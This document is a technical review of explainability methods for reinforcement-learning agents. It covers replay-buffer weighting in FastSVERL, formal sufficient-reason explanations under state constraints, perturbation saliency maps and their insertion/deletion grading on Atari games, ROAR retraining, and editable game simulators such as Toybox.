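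When FastSVERL learns from a replay buffer, the ideal weight for each stored state is p^π(s)/p^B(s), where p^B(s) is how often the state appears in the buffer. Neither probability is known, so FastSVERL instead weights each stored step by π(s, a)/π_t(s, a), the probability that the finished policy would take the stored action divided by the probability that the policy that collected the step would take it.

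This substitute can leave the error in v(K) uncorrected, because that error depends on the stored state but not on the stored action. If the old policy π_t chose the action, and could have chosen any action that π takes, the average weight at a state is the sum over actions of π_t(s, a) × π(s, a)/π_t(s, a), which equals 1. Suppose an early policy went left or right with equal probability in a state that the finished agent never visits, and the finished policy would always go right there. Steps to the left then get a weight of 0 and steps to the right get a weight of 2, so on average the state counts as much as before, although it should not count at all.

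Even so, the weighting reduced the error in the smallest Mastermind game, though fresh data from the finished policy reduced it further. Since the weights leave the expected emphasis on each state unchanged, the improvement presumably comes from the buffer being finite, or from the way FastSVERL rescales the weights within each training batch. The rescaling clearly matters, because in the gridworld with the missing square, raw weights were worse than no weights, while rescaled weights gave the best results of the methods that used old data. Limiting extreme weights, a common way to reduce noise, made the estimates worse.

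The paper suggests collecting more experience near the end of training, when the agent already behaves much like the finished policy, to cover more of the states that the finished policy visits. It also tests updating the explanation networks while the agent is still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors in the prediction values spiked when the agent improved suddenly, but they stayed fairly low with 10 or 50.

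Continuous states remain difficult for the conditional approach. The variant without the first network searches the buffer for states that match the known features exactly, and if every measurement is unique, the only match is the state being explained. Yeh and colleagues' result for exact matching then applies, and every feature gets equal credit regardless of what the policy does. The paper suggests learning a model of the steady-state distribution to fill the gaps between stored states, but such a model can generate the impossible states that the conditional approach was meant to exclude.

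## Proof: explanations that must hold for every allowed state

A Shapley value averages a policy's responses over many states, so one exception in a rare state barely changes it. A formal explanation is instead a set of features whose current values guarantee the action in every allowed state, whatever values the other features take. A program can prove such a guarantee, but people first have to decide which states to allow, and that choice often changes the explanation.

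### Sufficient sets of features

Let s be the state to explain and C the set of allowed states. A set of features E is sufficient if

for every x in C: if x_E = s_E, then π(x) = π(s)

The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers look for smaller sufficient sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) uses the term "sufficient reason" for a minimal set, while other papers use "abductive explanation" or "prime implicant".

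To test whether a set E is sufficient, a program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an allowed state that has the same values as s for the features in E but gets a different action. If the verifier proves that none exists, the set is sufficient. The simplest way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and try to drop each one in turn, which takes one search per feature. The result depends on the order in which features are tried and may not be the smallest possible sufficient set.

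The two sensors on one door, whose readings always agree, show how much C matters. The table gives the minimal explanations for going right at (1,1).

| What the network does when the sensors disagree | All four combinations allowed | Only (0,0) and (1,1) allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows sensor 1 | sensor 1 | either sensor alone |
| Follows sensor 2 | sensor 2 | either sensor alone |
| Goes right only if both read 1 | both sensors together | either sensor alone |
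| Goes right if either reads 1 | either sensor alone | either sensor alone |

When all combinations are allowed, the explanations distinguish "both" from "either", which marginal Shapley values could not do. When only the possible combinations are allowed, all four networks get the same explanations. One of these explanations can consist entirely of a sensor the network ignores, so the dispute over crediting unused features arises here too.

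### Ruling out impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, argue that a reason should not depend on what a classifier outputs for inputs that cannot occur. They therefore treat the classifier as undefined on those inputs, which in practice means assuming that every impossible input gets the decision being explained, so that it can never serve as a counterexample. Assuming the opposite decision for impossible inputs produces the longest explanations. In the door example, every network's explanation for going right would then have to include both sensors.

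One of their examples is a company that shortlists graduates based on which of four courses they took: logic, probability, artificial intelligence (AI) and knowledge representation. University rules allow only 9 of the 16 possible combinations. For a student who took just probability and AI, the unconstrained explanation is "took probability, took AI, did not take logic". The constrained explanation leaves out probability because AI requires it. For a student who took just logic and knowledge representation, the unconstrained explanation includes both courses, while the constrained one includes only knowledge representation.

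Gorji and Rubin prove that every unconstrained explanation contains a constrained one, so adding constraints never lengthens the shortest explanation, but it can increase the number of explanations. They trained a decision tree to classify whether X has won a finished game of noughts and crosses, and explained its output for a board with X across the top row and O in both bottom corners. There were 8 explanations without constraints, 11 once no square could hold both marks, and 46 once the players also had to take turns.

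One of the 46 explanations is that the centre, the middle right and the bottom middle are blank and O holds the bottom right corner. It doesn't mention X. It works because at most six squares are filled, so O has at most three marks, and every line through O's corner passes through a blank square. O can't have won, and a finished game with blank squares isn't a draw, so X must have won. The explanation correctly guarantees the tree's output on every board that meets the constraints, but it seems unlikely to describe how the tree reached that output. As with conditional attribution, constraints can make an explanation more about the game than about the model.

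In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract the constraints from data. Their program looks for rules that hold throughout the training set, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They tested it on 62 versions of 24 data sets. On a data set about income, the smallest explanations of a neural network's decisions shrank from an average of 7.51 features to 3.00. The benefit varied a lot, and for one type of model on loan data the average fell only from 1.99 to 1.80.

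Constraints have the opposite effect on contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the decision if their values changed. On the income data, the neural network's smallest contrastive explanations grew from 1.40 features to 2.15. Without constraints, changing someone's marital status alone might flip a decision, even though nobody with their other features could have that status. Ruling out these impossible combinations leaves fewer ways to change the decision.

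Yu and colleagues also used the rules to re-score explanations from other tools. When every combination of features was allowed, 59% of SHAP's explanations of neural networks were correct. Excluding combinations that broke a rule raised SHAP's score to 95% and LIME's from 8% to 48%. The explanations themselves did not change, so most of SHAP's apparent errors came from counterexamples that broke a rule.

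But the mined rules may be wrong. The program found roughly 2,000 rules per data set, and on average each rule held for about 99% of examples outside the training data. At that rate, a new example would break about 20 rules on average, although the failures may cluster in a few unusual examples. An explanation usually depends on only some of the rules, and Yu and colleagues provide an algorithm that identifies those rules so that a person can check them.

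Another problem with mining rules from an agent's rollouts is that the rules may describe the policy rather than the environment. In Taxi, a program would learn from a shortest-route policy that a loaded taxi bound for Red is never in the bottom right corner, although the environment allows it. An explanation that relied on this rule could fail as soon as something pushed the taxi off its route.

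### Explaining several steps at once

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extended formal explanations from single decisions to sequences. Suppose an agent passes through states s₁, …, s_k and takes actions a₁, …, a_k. An explanation now has a set of features for each step, E₁, …, E_k, some of which may be empty. It must guarantee all k actions for every sequence x₁, …, x_k that meets two conditions:

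- Each xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on the features in Eᵢ.
- The transition rules allow each state to follow from the previous one, given the action the policy takes there.

The second condition shortens explanations because information carries over between steps. If a target never moves, fixing its position at the first step also fixes it at every later step.

This condition limits only the states after the first. Bassan and colleagues restrict start states when they define a run, but their formula for an explanation omits this restriction, so x₁ can be any combination of feature values. In Taxi, the formula would include sequences that begin in one of the 96 unreachable states. The guarantee still covers every real run, but some explanations may be longer than necessary.

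They tested the approach in two environments. One, GridWorld, is a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent receives its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and readings from four obstacle sensors, each with three possible values. That makes 10⁴ × 3⁴ = 810,000 combinations. After a known move, the rules determine all four coordinates and leave at most two possible values for the forward sensor and three for each of the others, so at most 2 × 3³ = 54 combinations can come next. The policy networks had two layers of 8 neurons.

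The other environment used TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with seven distance sensors spaced 30 degrees apart, plus inputs for the angle and distance to its target. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward, and its networks had two layers of 32 neurons. When the robot turns by 30 degrees, six of the distance readings shift by one sensor, the angle changes by a known amount and the distance to the target stays the same, so only one of the nine inputs is new. Bassan and colleagues considered only runs in which every step except possibly the last was a turn, so they did not have to model how the readings change as the robot drives.

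### Four ways to search, and their run times

The most direct method puts all k steps into one query, which requires k copies of the network. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so the time may grow exponentially with the size of the query. A much faster method explains each step separately and joins the results. This keeps the guarantee but ignores the transition rules, so the combined explanation may contain unnecessary features.

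An incremental method drops features from the first state while holding all later states fixed, then does the same for the second state, and so on. By step i, the features kept so far already guarantee the earlier actions, so the query can include those actions as fixed and needs only one copy of the network.

The reverse method first looks for small changes that would alter an action, then works backwards from each altered state to check whether earlier states could lead to it. It discards changes that the transition rules make impossible. Every sufficient set must include at least one feature from each remaining change, because otherwise that change could still happen. The smallest set that does so is the minimum explanation.

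Bassan and colleagues recorded 100 runs in each environment, 6 to 14 steps long in GridWorld and 6 to 8 in TurtleBot. They cut each run off after every possible number of steps, which gave 931 GridWorld sequences and 647 TurtleBot sequences. They limited each search to three hours per step. The times and sizes below are averages over the searches that finished.

| Method | GridWorld: time, features, finished | TurtleBot: time, features, finished |
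|---|---|---|
| Minimal, each step separately | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Minimal, one query | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
| Minimal, incremental | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
| Minimum, each step separately | 4 s, 35, 98.3% | 77 s, 17, 100% |
| Minimum, one query | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
| Minimum, incremental | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Minimum, reverse | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

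Using the transition rules cut the average minimal explanation from 34 features to 18 in GridWorld and from 24 to 6 in TurtleBot. The larger reduction in TurtleBot makes sense because a turn determines eight of the nine inputs. In one eight-step GridWorld run, 5 of the 64 feature values were enough to guarantee the whole route.

In the table, minimum explanations for GridWorld average 14 features with the single query and 7 with the reverse method. This is puzzling because a minimum explanation should have the same size whichever method finds it. The two averages cover different sequences, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the gap.

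Bassan and colleagues also had LIME and SHAP choose as many features as the minimum explanation contained, then checked whether those features were sufficient. For single steps, LIME succeeded in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP in 2% and 23%. For longer sequences, neither exceeded 2.1%. This is good evidence that high attribution scores don't identify sufficient sets, although neither tool was designed to find them. Some of the counterexamples may also begin in states that cannot occur, and Yu and colleagues' re-scored explanations suggest that this could matter.

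In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) continue this line of work by defining sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "every request eventually gets a reply". They then generalise both to a symbolic form and demonstrate the approach with a prototype.

### When the allowed set is too large or too small

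Few environments come with an exact list of reachable states, so the allowed set is usually an estimate. If the estimate contains every reachable state and some others, any explanation that holds on it also holds on the reachable states. However, the explanation may be longer than necessary, because it may include features that only rule out counterexamples that can't occur. The second sensor is an example, for the network that needs both sensors to read 1.

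A sample of visited states has the opposite problem, because it can miss states that are reachable. Suppose sensor 2 occasionally fails, so that (1,0) is reachable, but a log of the agent's behaviour contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Based on the log, "sensor 1 reads 1" explains going right. But the network does not go right at (1,0), so the explanation is false when the sensor fails, which is when an engineer might need it.

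A sample can still support a statistical claim. Suppose someone draws 3,000 fresh, independent samples from the visited states that match the explanation, and the policy takes the expected action in all of them. They can then be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.1% of such visits. That may not be good enough if a rare failure would have serious consequences.

Much of the work on neural networks uses a different allowed set. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds provably minimal explanations within a small ball around the input. Such a ball can contain invalid inputs and miss reachable states. If the radius is below 1, the ball around (1,1) contains no other combination of door readings, so an explanation that holds within it may not hold at (1,0).

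Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider using a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, to select the inputs for which an explanation must hold. They prove that the computational difficulty of finding explanations can depend heavily on how complex a distribution the detector can express. The detector also has to be accurate, since the guarantee doesn't cover any reachable state that it rejects.

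Over-estimating the range of the network's outputs also preserves the guarantee. *FAME* (2026) calculates bounds certain to contain the outputs and requires the decision to hold throughout them. Loose bounds can make a feature look necessary when it isn't, so the explanations are sufficient but may not be minimal.

### What it costs to compute the reachable states

In a small discrete environment, a program can begin at every start state and follow every action until it finds no new states. Taxi has 400 states in which the agent acts and six actions, so the search checks 2,400 transitions. The largest game used to train FastSVERL had at least 280 billion states, and storing one bit for each would take at least 35 gigabytes.

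Following only the policy's own actions gives a smaller set of states, but the guarantee doesn't extend to off-policy states. The guarantee covers disturbances only if the transition rules include them.

When states are continuous, programs track regions rather than individual points. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) starts with a box, meaning a lower and an upper bound for each feature. At each step, it uses polynomials with a bounded error to calculate a new box certain to contain every state the system could be in. Overestimation can compound from step to step, and if it widens the box by 5% each time, the box is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps.

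Boxes can also lose the relationships that make constraints useful. The smallest box around (0,0) and (1,1) is the whole square, including (1,0) and (0,1). An explanation calculated from that box would be as long as one calculated without the constraint. Preserving the sensors' agreement requires a more detailed description of the region, which takes more computation.

The policy adds to the computation because the program must bound the network's output over each region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that safety certificates and similar guarantees are becoming harder to provide as policies grow. One response is to train policies that are easier to analyse. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide the inputs into finitely many regions and take a constant action in each, which avoids much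 of the work of bounding a network over continuous regions. In earlier experiments, controllers of this type could match ordinary neural networks on difficult tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid. This approach helps people who are still choosing a controller, but not those who must explain a network already in use.

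## Scores computed on altered images

Formal explanations require a set of allowed states, and for most video games nobody has written one down. Researchers who want to explain an agent that plays from the screen usually alter the picture and see how the network responds. This produces a saliency map, a heat map showing which regions changed the output most when altered. Many researchers then grade the maps by altering the picture again, so frames the game cannot produce can affect both the explanation and its score.

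### Blurring part of the screen

The best-known method for game-playing agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Saulières picks it to illustrate explanations based on feature importance, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses its blur, although it measures the effect on an inner layer of the network. The original agents receive an 80-by-80 greyscale frame at each step, and the method works like this:

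1. Run the network on the current frame I and record u(I), its scores for the actions before it converts them to probabilities.
2. Make a blurred copy A of the frame and mix it into the original around a pixel (i, j), which gives Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask M fades with distance from (i, j) along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Run the network on Φ, leaving all earlier frames unchanged, and record the saliency S = ½‖u(I) − u(Φ)‖², which is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores.
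4. Repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 positions, and enlarge the result to cover the screen.

A second map uses the change in the agent's estimate of future reward instead of its action scores.

The blur leaves a single bright pixel on a dark background with less than 2% of its brightness, so a small ball becomes a faint smudge. Atari games draw balls and paddles as solid blocks and can't produce this smudge, so the altered frame is an invalid input. In an area of one flat colour, the blur changes nothing and the saliency is zero, even if the agent's policy depends on the area being empty.

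Greydanus and colleagues used a blur rather than a grey square because a square would add new edges and colours. They interpret the blur as making the policy less certain about where an object is. That is a reasonable hope, but the network never saw blurred patches in training, so training did not teach it to treat them as uncertainty.

Their best evidence comes from agents trained to copy an expert player. At the top of each frame, they added "hint" pixels that encoded the expert's most likely action, and they gave a control group random hints instead. They couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. So the method can detect a feature that an agent uses heavily. However, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this is the only case in which the researchers verified a map, and that they had added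 the feature themselves.

They did not check their other interpretations of the maps this way. In Pong, the map suggested that the agent paid little attention to the ball while setting up a winning shot. This agent has a memory of earlier frames, so the map may only mean that the current frame adds little to the information about the ball already in memory. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) concluded in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that such maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

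### Removing objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects instead. Their program finds objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, then paints over one object at a time in the background colour. If s is the original state, s_o the state without the object and Q(s, a) the network's estimate of future reward after action a, the object's score is

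w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

A positive score means the object is good for the agent, and a negative score means the agent would expect more reward without it.

The altered frames look much more natural than blurred ones, and the game can produce some of them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the character eats every pellet she passes, so a frame with one more pellet missing at the end of her trail is ordinary, but one with a single gap in the middle of an untouched row is not. The agents also receive the three previous frames, so if the program paints over the object only in the newest one, the object vanishes between frames. The game may not allow this even if each frame is possible on its own.

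### Isolating the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that both methods highlight features that have little to do with the action being explained. In one of its chess positions, White plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so both methods highlight it.

Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities. The first, Δp, is the drop in the chosen action's share when a softmax converts the Q-values to proportions that sum to 1. The second, K, measures how little the alteration changes the balance among the other actions. It equals 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the other actions' proportions after and before the alteration. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

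S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose a network gives three actions Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and chooses the first. The table applies all three formulas to some possible effects of an alteration.

| Effect of the alteration | Greydanus | Iyer | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action's value falls by 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Only one other action's value rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |

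SARFA correctly ignores the uniform drop, which corresponds to the white queen. K is supposed to reduce the score in the last row but barely does, since the score would be 0.27 without it.

For chess, Puri and colleagues alter the board by removing a piece. They skip any removal that would leave an illegal position, so the altered boards are usually positions that some game could reach. The king never gets a score, because a legal position must include it. Their Atari experiments use the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues, so their method, SARFA, changes the scoring of the network's reaction but not the altered images. They acknowledge that their alterations can produce invalid states, such as Pong without a paddle, and that removing pieces can't measure the importance of an empty square.

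Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles as a test of SARFA. SARFA's scores matched the majority's choices well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measures agreement with people, but an agent may find the right move for reasons people wouldn't give.

### Insertion and deletion scores

*RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, introduced two scores that avoid human judgement. Both rank the pixels from most to least important according to the saliency map. The deletion score replaces pixels with a filler, such as black, in that order. The network processes the altured image after each step, and the score is the area under the curve of its outputs. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the output should fall quickly, so a small area is good. The insertion score starts with an image that is all filler and restores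 the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

Take the two sensors on one door, which always agree, and suppose the door is open and the filler is 0. If a map ranks sensor 1 above sensor 2, the test changes the input from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (1,1). The network's probabilities of going right on these inputs are 0, c and 1, so the map scores their average, (1 + c)/3. With the opposite ranking, the middle input is (0,1), where the probability is d, and the score is (1 + d)/3. If the agent follows sensor 1, then c = 1 and d = 0, and the first map correctly scores higher. But the scores differ only because of the network's outputs on (1,0) and (0,1), two states that never occur.

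Researchers disagree about which score is better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black one that is far from anything the network was trained on. It also finds that insertion gives higher scores to maps that spread importance widely, which helps RISE, while its own method does best on deletion. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, use only insertion because they consider deletion too similar to how the maps are made. Both objections seem right, so each score has at least one problem.

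### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues trained agents with the deep Q-network algorithm on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five ways of making saliency maps:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a square of one colour across the screen.
- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE averages the network's outputs over many random masks.
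- LIME blacks out combinations of larger segments to make its altered copies. They tried it with three ways of dividing the screen.
- SARFA was tested mainly with black circles.

The insertion test restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, for 1,000 states of each game. It uses two fillers, black and random pixels. Because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is, the test also measures the Q-value divided by its value for the complete frame, and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's typical prospects in that state.

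Before the final test, Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings. They kept those that scored well on this same kind of test with both fillers and took at most three seconds per map, but no method did well throughout. Occlusion Sensitivity was best for Q-values and SARFA for the advantage, but only with the black filler. The results reversed when they remade these maps with grey squares or blur. The table gives the average areas for two of the games.

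| Map (output measured) | Ms. Pac-Man: black, random filler | Frostbite: black, random filler |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares (Q-value) | 3.08, 0.54 | 5.65, 0.56 |
| Occlusion with grey squares (Q-value) | 0.32, 2.98 | 0.50, 3.54 |
| Random map (Q-value) | 0.53, 0.85 | 0.51, 0.88 |
| SARFA with black circles (advantage) | 1.70, −0.74 | 1.22, 0.20 |
| SARFA with blur (advantage) | 0.23, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.73 |
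| Random map (advantage) | 0.06, −0.22 | 0.16, 0.40 |

Maps made with black did well when the test also used black, but did roughly as badly as random maps, or worse, when it used random pixels. Breakout was an exception to this pattern, as LIME did best there on most measures. Standard deviations across states were often as large as the averages.

Some scores are also suspiciously large. The Q-values are relative to the complete frame, so an area of 5.65 means the Frostbite agent valued partly restored screens at several times the value of the real one. A few states with small original values may account for much of this, and some of the increase could be reasonable, since a screen that doesn't yet show the dangers looks safer. But a map can then score highly by making the agent overestimate a screen's value, which has little to do with explaining its decision. Huber and colleagues also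 found that their agents sometimes valued a completely altered screen above the real one.

### Why the grading is circular

A perturbation map is made by covering regions of an image and measuring how strongly the network reacts, and insertion and deletion tests score the map using the same kind of measurement. If the network responds oddly to black patches, a map made with black patches will include that response, and a test that also uses black will give the map a higher score for it. A good score may therefore mean that the map found what the agent uses during play, or only that the map and the test measured the same reaction to unfamiliar input.

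The reversal in Huber and colleagues' results is fairly direct evidence of this, because they changed only the alteration and kept the same method and agent. They conclude that such maps describe sensitivity to one type of alteration, and advise researchers to choose a type that is meaningful for their application. A map may still be useful to an engineer who expects dirt on a camera and wants to know how a policy responds to dark patches.

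Work on image classifiers has found similar problems. In an experiment in *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the filler. Explanations can also be designed for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the insertion and deletion areas, and checks the results with two types of alteration because the scores are sensitive to that choice. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, then examines the hidden computation behind the score. It argues that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular series of altered images, not how the network computes that output.

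One of Huber and colleagues' tests evaluates saliency maps without altering the image any further. It replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checks whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed relatively little when they randomised the output layer. Replacing the blur with black made almost no difference, but measuring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism. Passing this test doesn't show that a method is good, because a map could depend on every weight and still mostly reflect the network's reactions to frames the environment cannot produce.

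### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing the classifier unfamiliar images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with an average colour in every training and test image, then trains a new classifier from scratch. The new classifier was trained on images containing this filler, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information.

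A standard classifier recognised 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. Three popular attribution methods had looked good without retraining, but after retraining their pixel rankings were no better than random ones.

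Retraining has its own problems. If sensor 1 disappears from the door example, a retrained agent learns to use sensor 2 and performs as well as before, even if the original agent relied entirely on sensor 1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test evaluates a different model and that redundant features can hide a drop in performance until every copy is removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can be a clue, as when a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test is persistently biased by how blurry the maps are.

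Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs needs a better argument. They say that a particular trained network's confidence clearly dropped because someone replaced the features, and that asking what it would have done if it were familiar with such inputs is asking about a different network. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike any in training, the output and its explanation depend heavily on the random initial weights and on design choices. The uncorrected table entries in Taxi have the same problem.

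Their remedy changes the training of the model that people will use. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same correct label but most of its words hidden. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six data sets, and raised accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 points.

Training models with hidden words also changed the scores of explanations. One of Hase and colleagues' measures is how much confidence a model loses when it sees only the words an explanation selected, so lower is better. On a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanation method Anchors scored better than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0), but worse for models trained with hidden words (31.0 against 27.1). Scores often got worse after the extra training. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to find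 a few words that push a model's confidence to an extreme. The comparison is between different trained models, so it doesn't prove the earlier ranking wrong, but it shows how much these scores depend on whether hidden words are familiar to the model.

### Why retraining is harder for a policy

ROAR works on a fixed set of images and needs one saliency map for each. A policy gathers its own data, so if researchers hide the important pixels and retrain the agent, it will act differently and reach different states. The saliency maps for those states would still come from the original agent, which may never have visited them.

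The results of retraining would also be hard to interpret. A retrained agent might score badly because the hidden pixels mattered or because it explored poorly. It might score well because it could work out a hidden ball's position from earlier frames. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Greydanus and colleagues trained each agent on 40 million frames. Making a map for every frame from 256 altered copies would take about 10 billion runs of the network for one agent at one level of removal, and ROAR trains five models at every level.

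One could instead record the original agent, hide pixels in the recording and train a new network to predict the agent's actions. This keeps the data fixed, but it measures which pixels help predict the action in the states the agent visited. As with conditional attribution, a pixel can help predict the action even if the policy ignores it.

Hase and colleagues' remedy would mean hiding parts of the screen throughout the agent's training. This can't help explain an agent that is already trained. Hiding parts of the screen may also change the best action. A partly hidden photograph of a bird still has the label "bird", but an agent that can't see the ball may do best to move to the middle and wait.

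Researchers often skip retraining and measure how much performance falls when they remove the features that the explanation marked as critical, as in the definition of fidelity in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They may also remove the other features and check that performance barely falls. If the agent keeps playing on altered frames, errors can compound, because a single odd reaction may take it to states its policy would not normally reach, where it plays badly for reasons unrelated to the hidden feature.

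### More realistic fillings and newer benchmarks

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) use a generative model to replace a region with plausible content based on the rest of the image. They report more compact saliency maps with fewer artefacts than blurring or noise produces.

In a game, a good generative model might restore the object that a patch was meant to hide. If the patch covers the ball in the middle of a Pong rally, a realistic filling puts the ball back somewhere in the patch, because there is no ball on the rest of the screen. If the model is also given earlier frames, it can put the ball back in almost exactly the same place. The policy's output then barely changes, so the ball gets almost no saliency even if the agent depends on it. Measuring the effect of removing the ball requires showing the agent a screen without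 one, which may never occur during a rally.

Some evidence from text also counts against realistic fillings. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, and averaging over plausible replacements from a language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. They take this as a sign that the inputs were less like the classifier's training data. The replacements might instead have lowered accuracy by changing the text's meaning, since replacing "excellent" with "terrible" produces a normal review with the wrong label.

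Two benchmarks from 2026 grade attribution maps without erasing pixels. One of them, *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, provides a version of the Atari console whose workings are completely known, so researchers can compare an attribution with the true computation. This removes the circularity of scoring maps on altered images, but a method that correctly explains the console may still fail on a trained policy.

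*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which uses policies for the open-world survival game Crafter. A language model reads a written explanation of a policy and predicts what the policy will do in a state the model hasn't seen. The score is the share of correct predictions, so like any fidelity score it depends on the test states. Because the language model could guess some actions from general knowledge of the game, the benchmark uses policies with distinct preferences. The tools that produce the explanations can still use altered states. The paper treats two of these tools, a search for counterfactual states and a state editor, as inherently faithful because each result is checked against the policy. This check confirms what the policy outputs for an edited state, but doesn't show that the game could produce that state.

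## Experiments that change the game itself

Some researchers change the game's internal state, such as an enemy's position, and let the game's own code draw the new screen, whereas blurring a patch of the screen changes only the image. Because the game's code draws the frame, it is a valid input even if no sequence of moves leads to the state it shows.

### How an editable simulator works

Most research on Atari agents uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original cartridge programs. Their source code isn't public, and the hidden state is stored unlabelled in the console's 128 bytes of memory. To avoid these problems, Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, a copy of the maze game Amidar. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments, earns a reward for crossing each one for the first time, and dies on touching any of five enemies. Intervenidar lets researchers fill in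 segments, move the player or remove enemies without rewriting any code.

Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, presented a suite of rewritten games that grew to include Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A test in Toybox works like this:

1. Pause the game and export its state as a set of named values, such as the ball's position and which bricks remain.
2. Change one or more of the values.
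3. Load the values back, so that the drawing code produces a matching screen.
4. Let the agent play on, and record its actions, its score or a saliency map.

The last step is much harder with edited pictures, because the game draws the next frame from the unchanged hidden state. Someone who paints over an enemy has to do it again in every frame, and the invisible enemy can still kill the player.

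An edit can appear correctly on screen and still not last. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out in *TOYBOX* that Amidar's enemies seem to follow a timetable that fixes their position at each moment. If a researcher moves an enemy, it appears in the new place and then jumps to its next scheduled position. Toybox therefore also offers movement rules under which an enemy continues from wherever the researcher put it.

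A mid-game edit can also conflict with earlier frames, for example by showing the agent an enemy that has crossed half the board in an instant. Witty and colleagues avoided this by making all their changes before play began.

### An agent on boards it could never reach

Witty and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on Intervenidar. Their baseline agent stopped improving after about 50 million actions. They also tested copies of it saved earlier in training, agents with smaller networks, and agents that began each training episode with 30 or 50 random actions. Amidar has a fixed start and no randomness, so an agent that always takes its highest-valued action plays the same game every time and visits only the states along that one route.

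In some off-policy tests, the agent took control of a game after one of four people or a differently trained agent had played it for 100 to 900 steps. In others, the agent played its own game for 100 to 900 steps and then took 10 or 20 random actions.

The experiments on unreachable states used five kinds of change to the start of the game. A low score after a change could simply mean that the altered game is harder, so the experiments also included a benchmark agent trained on each altered version.

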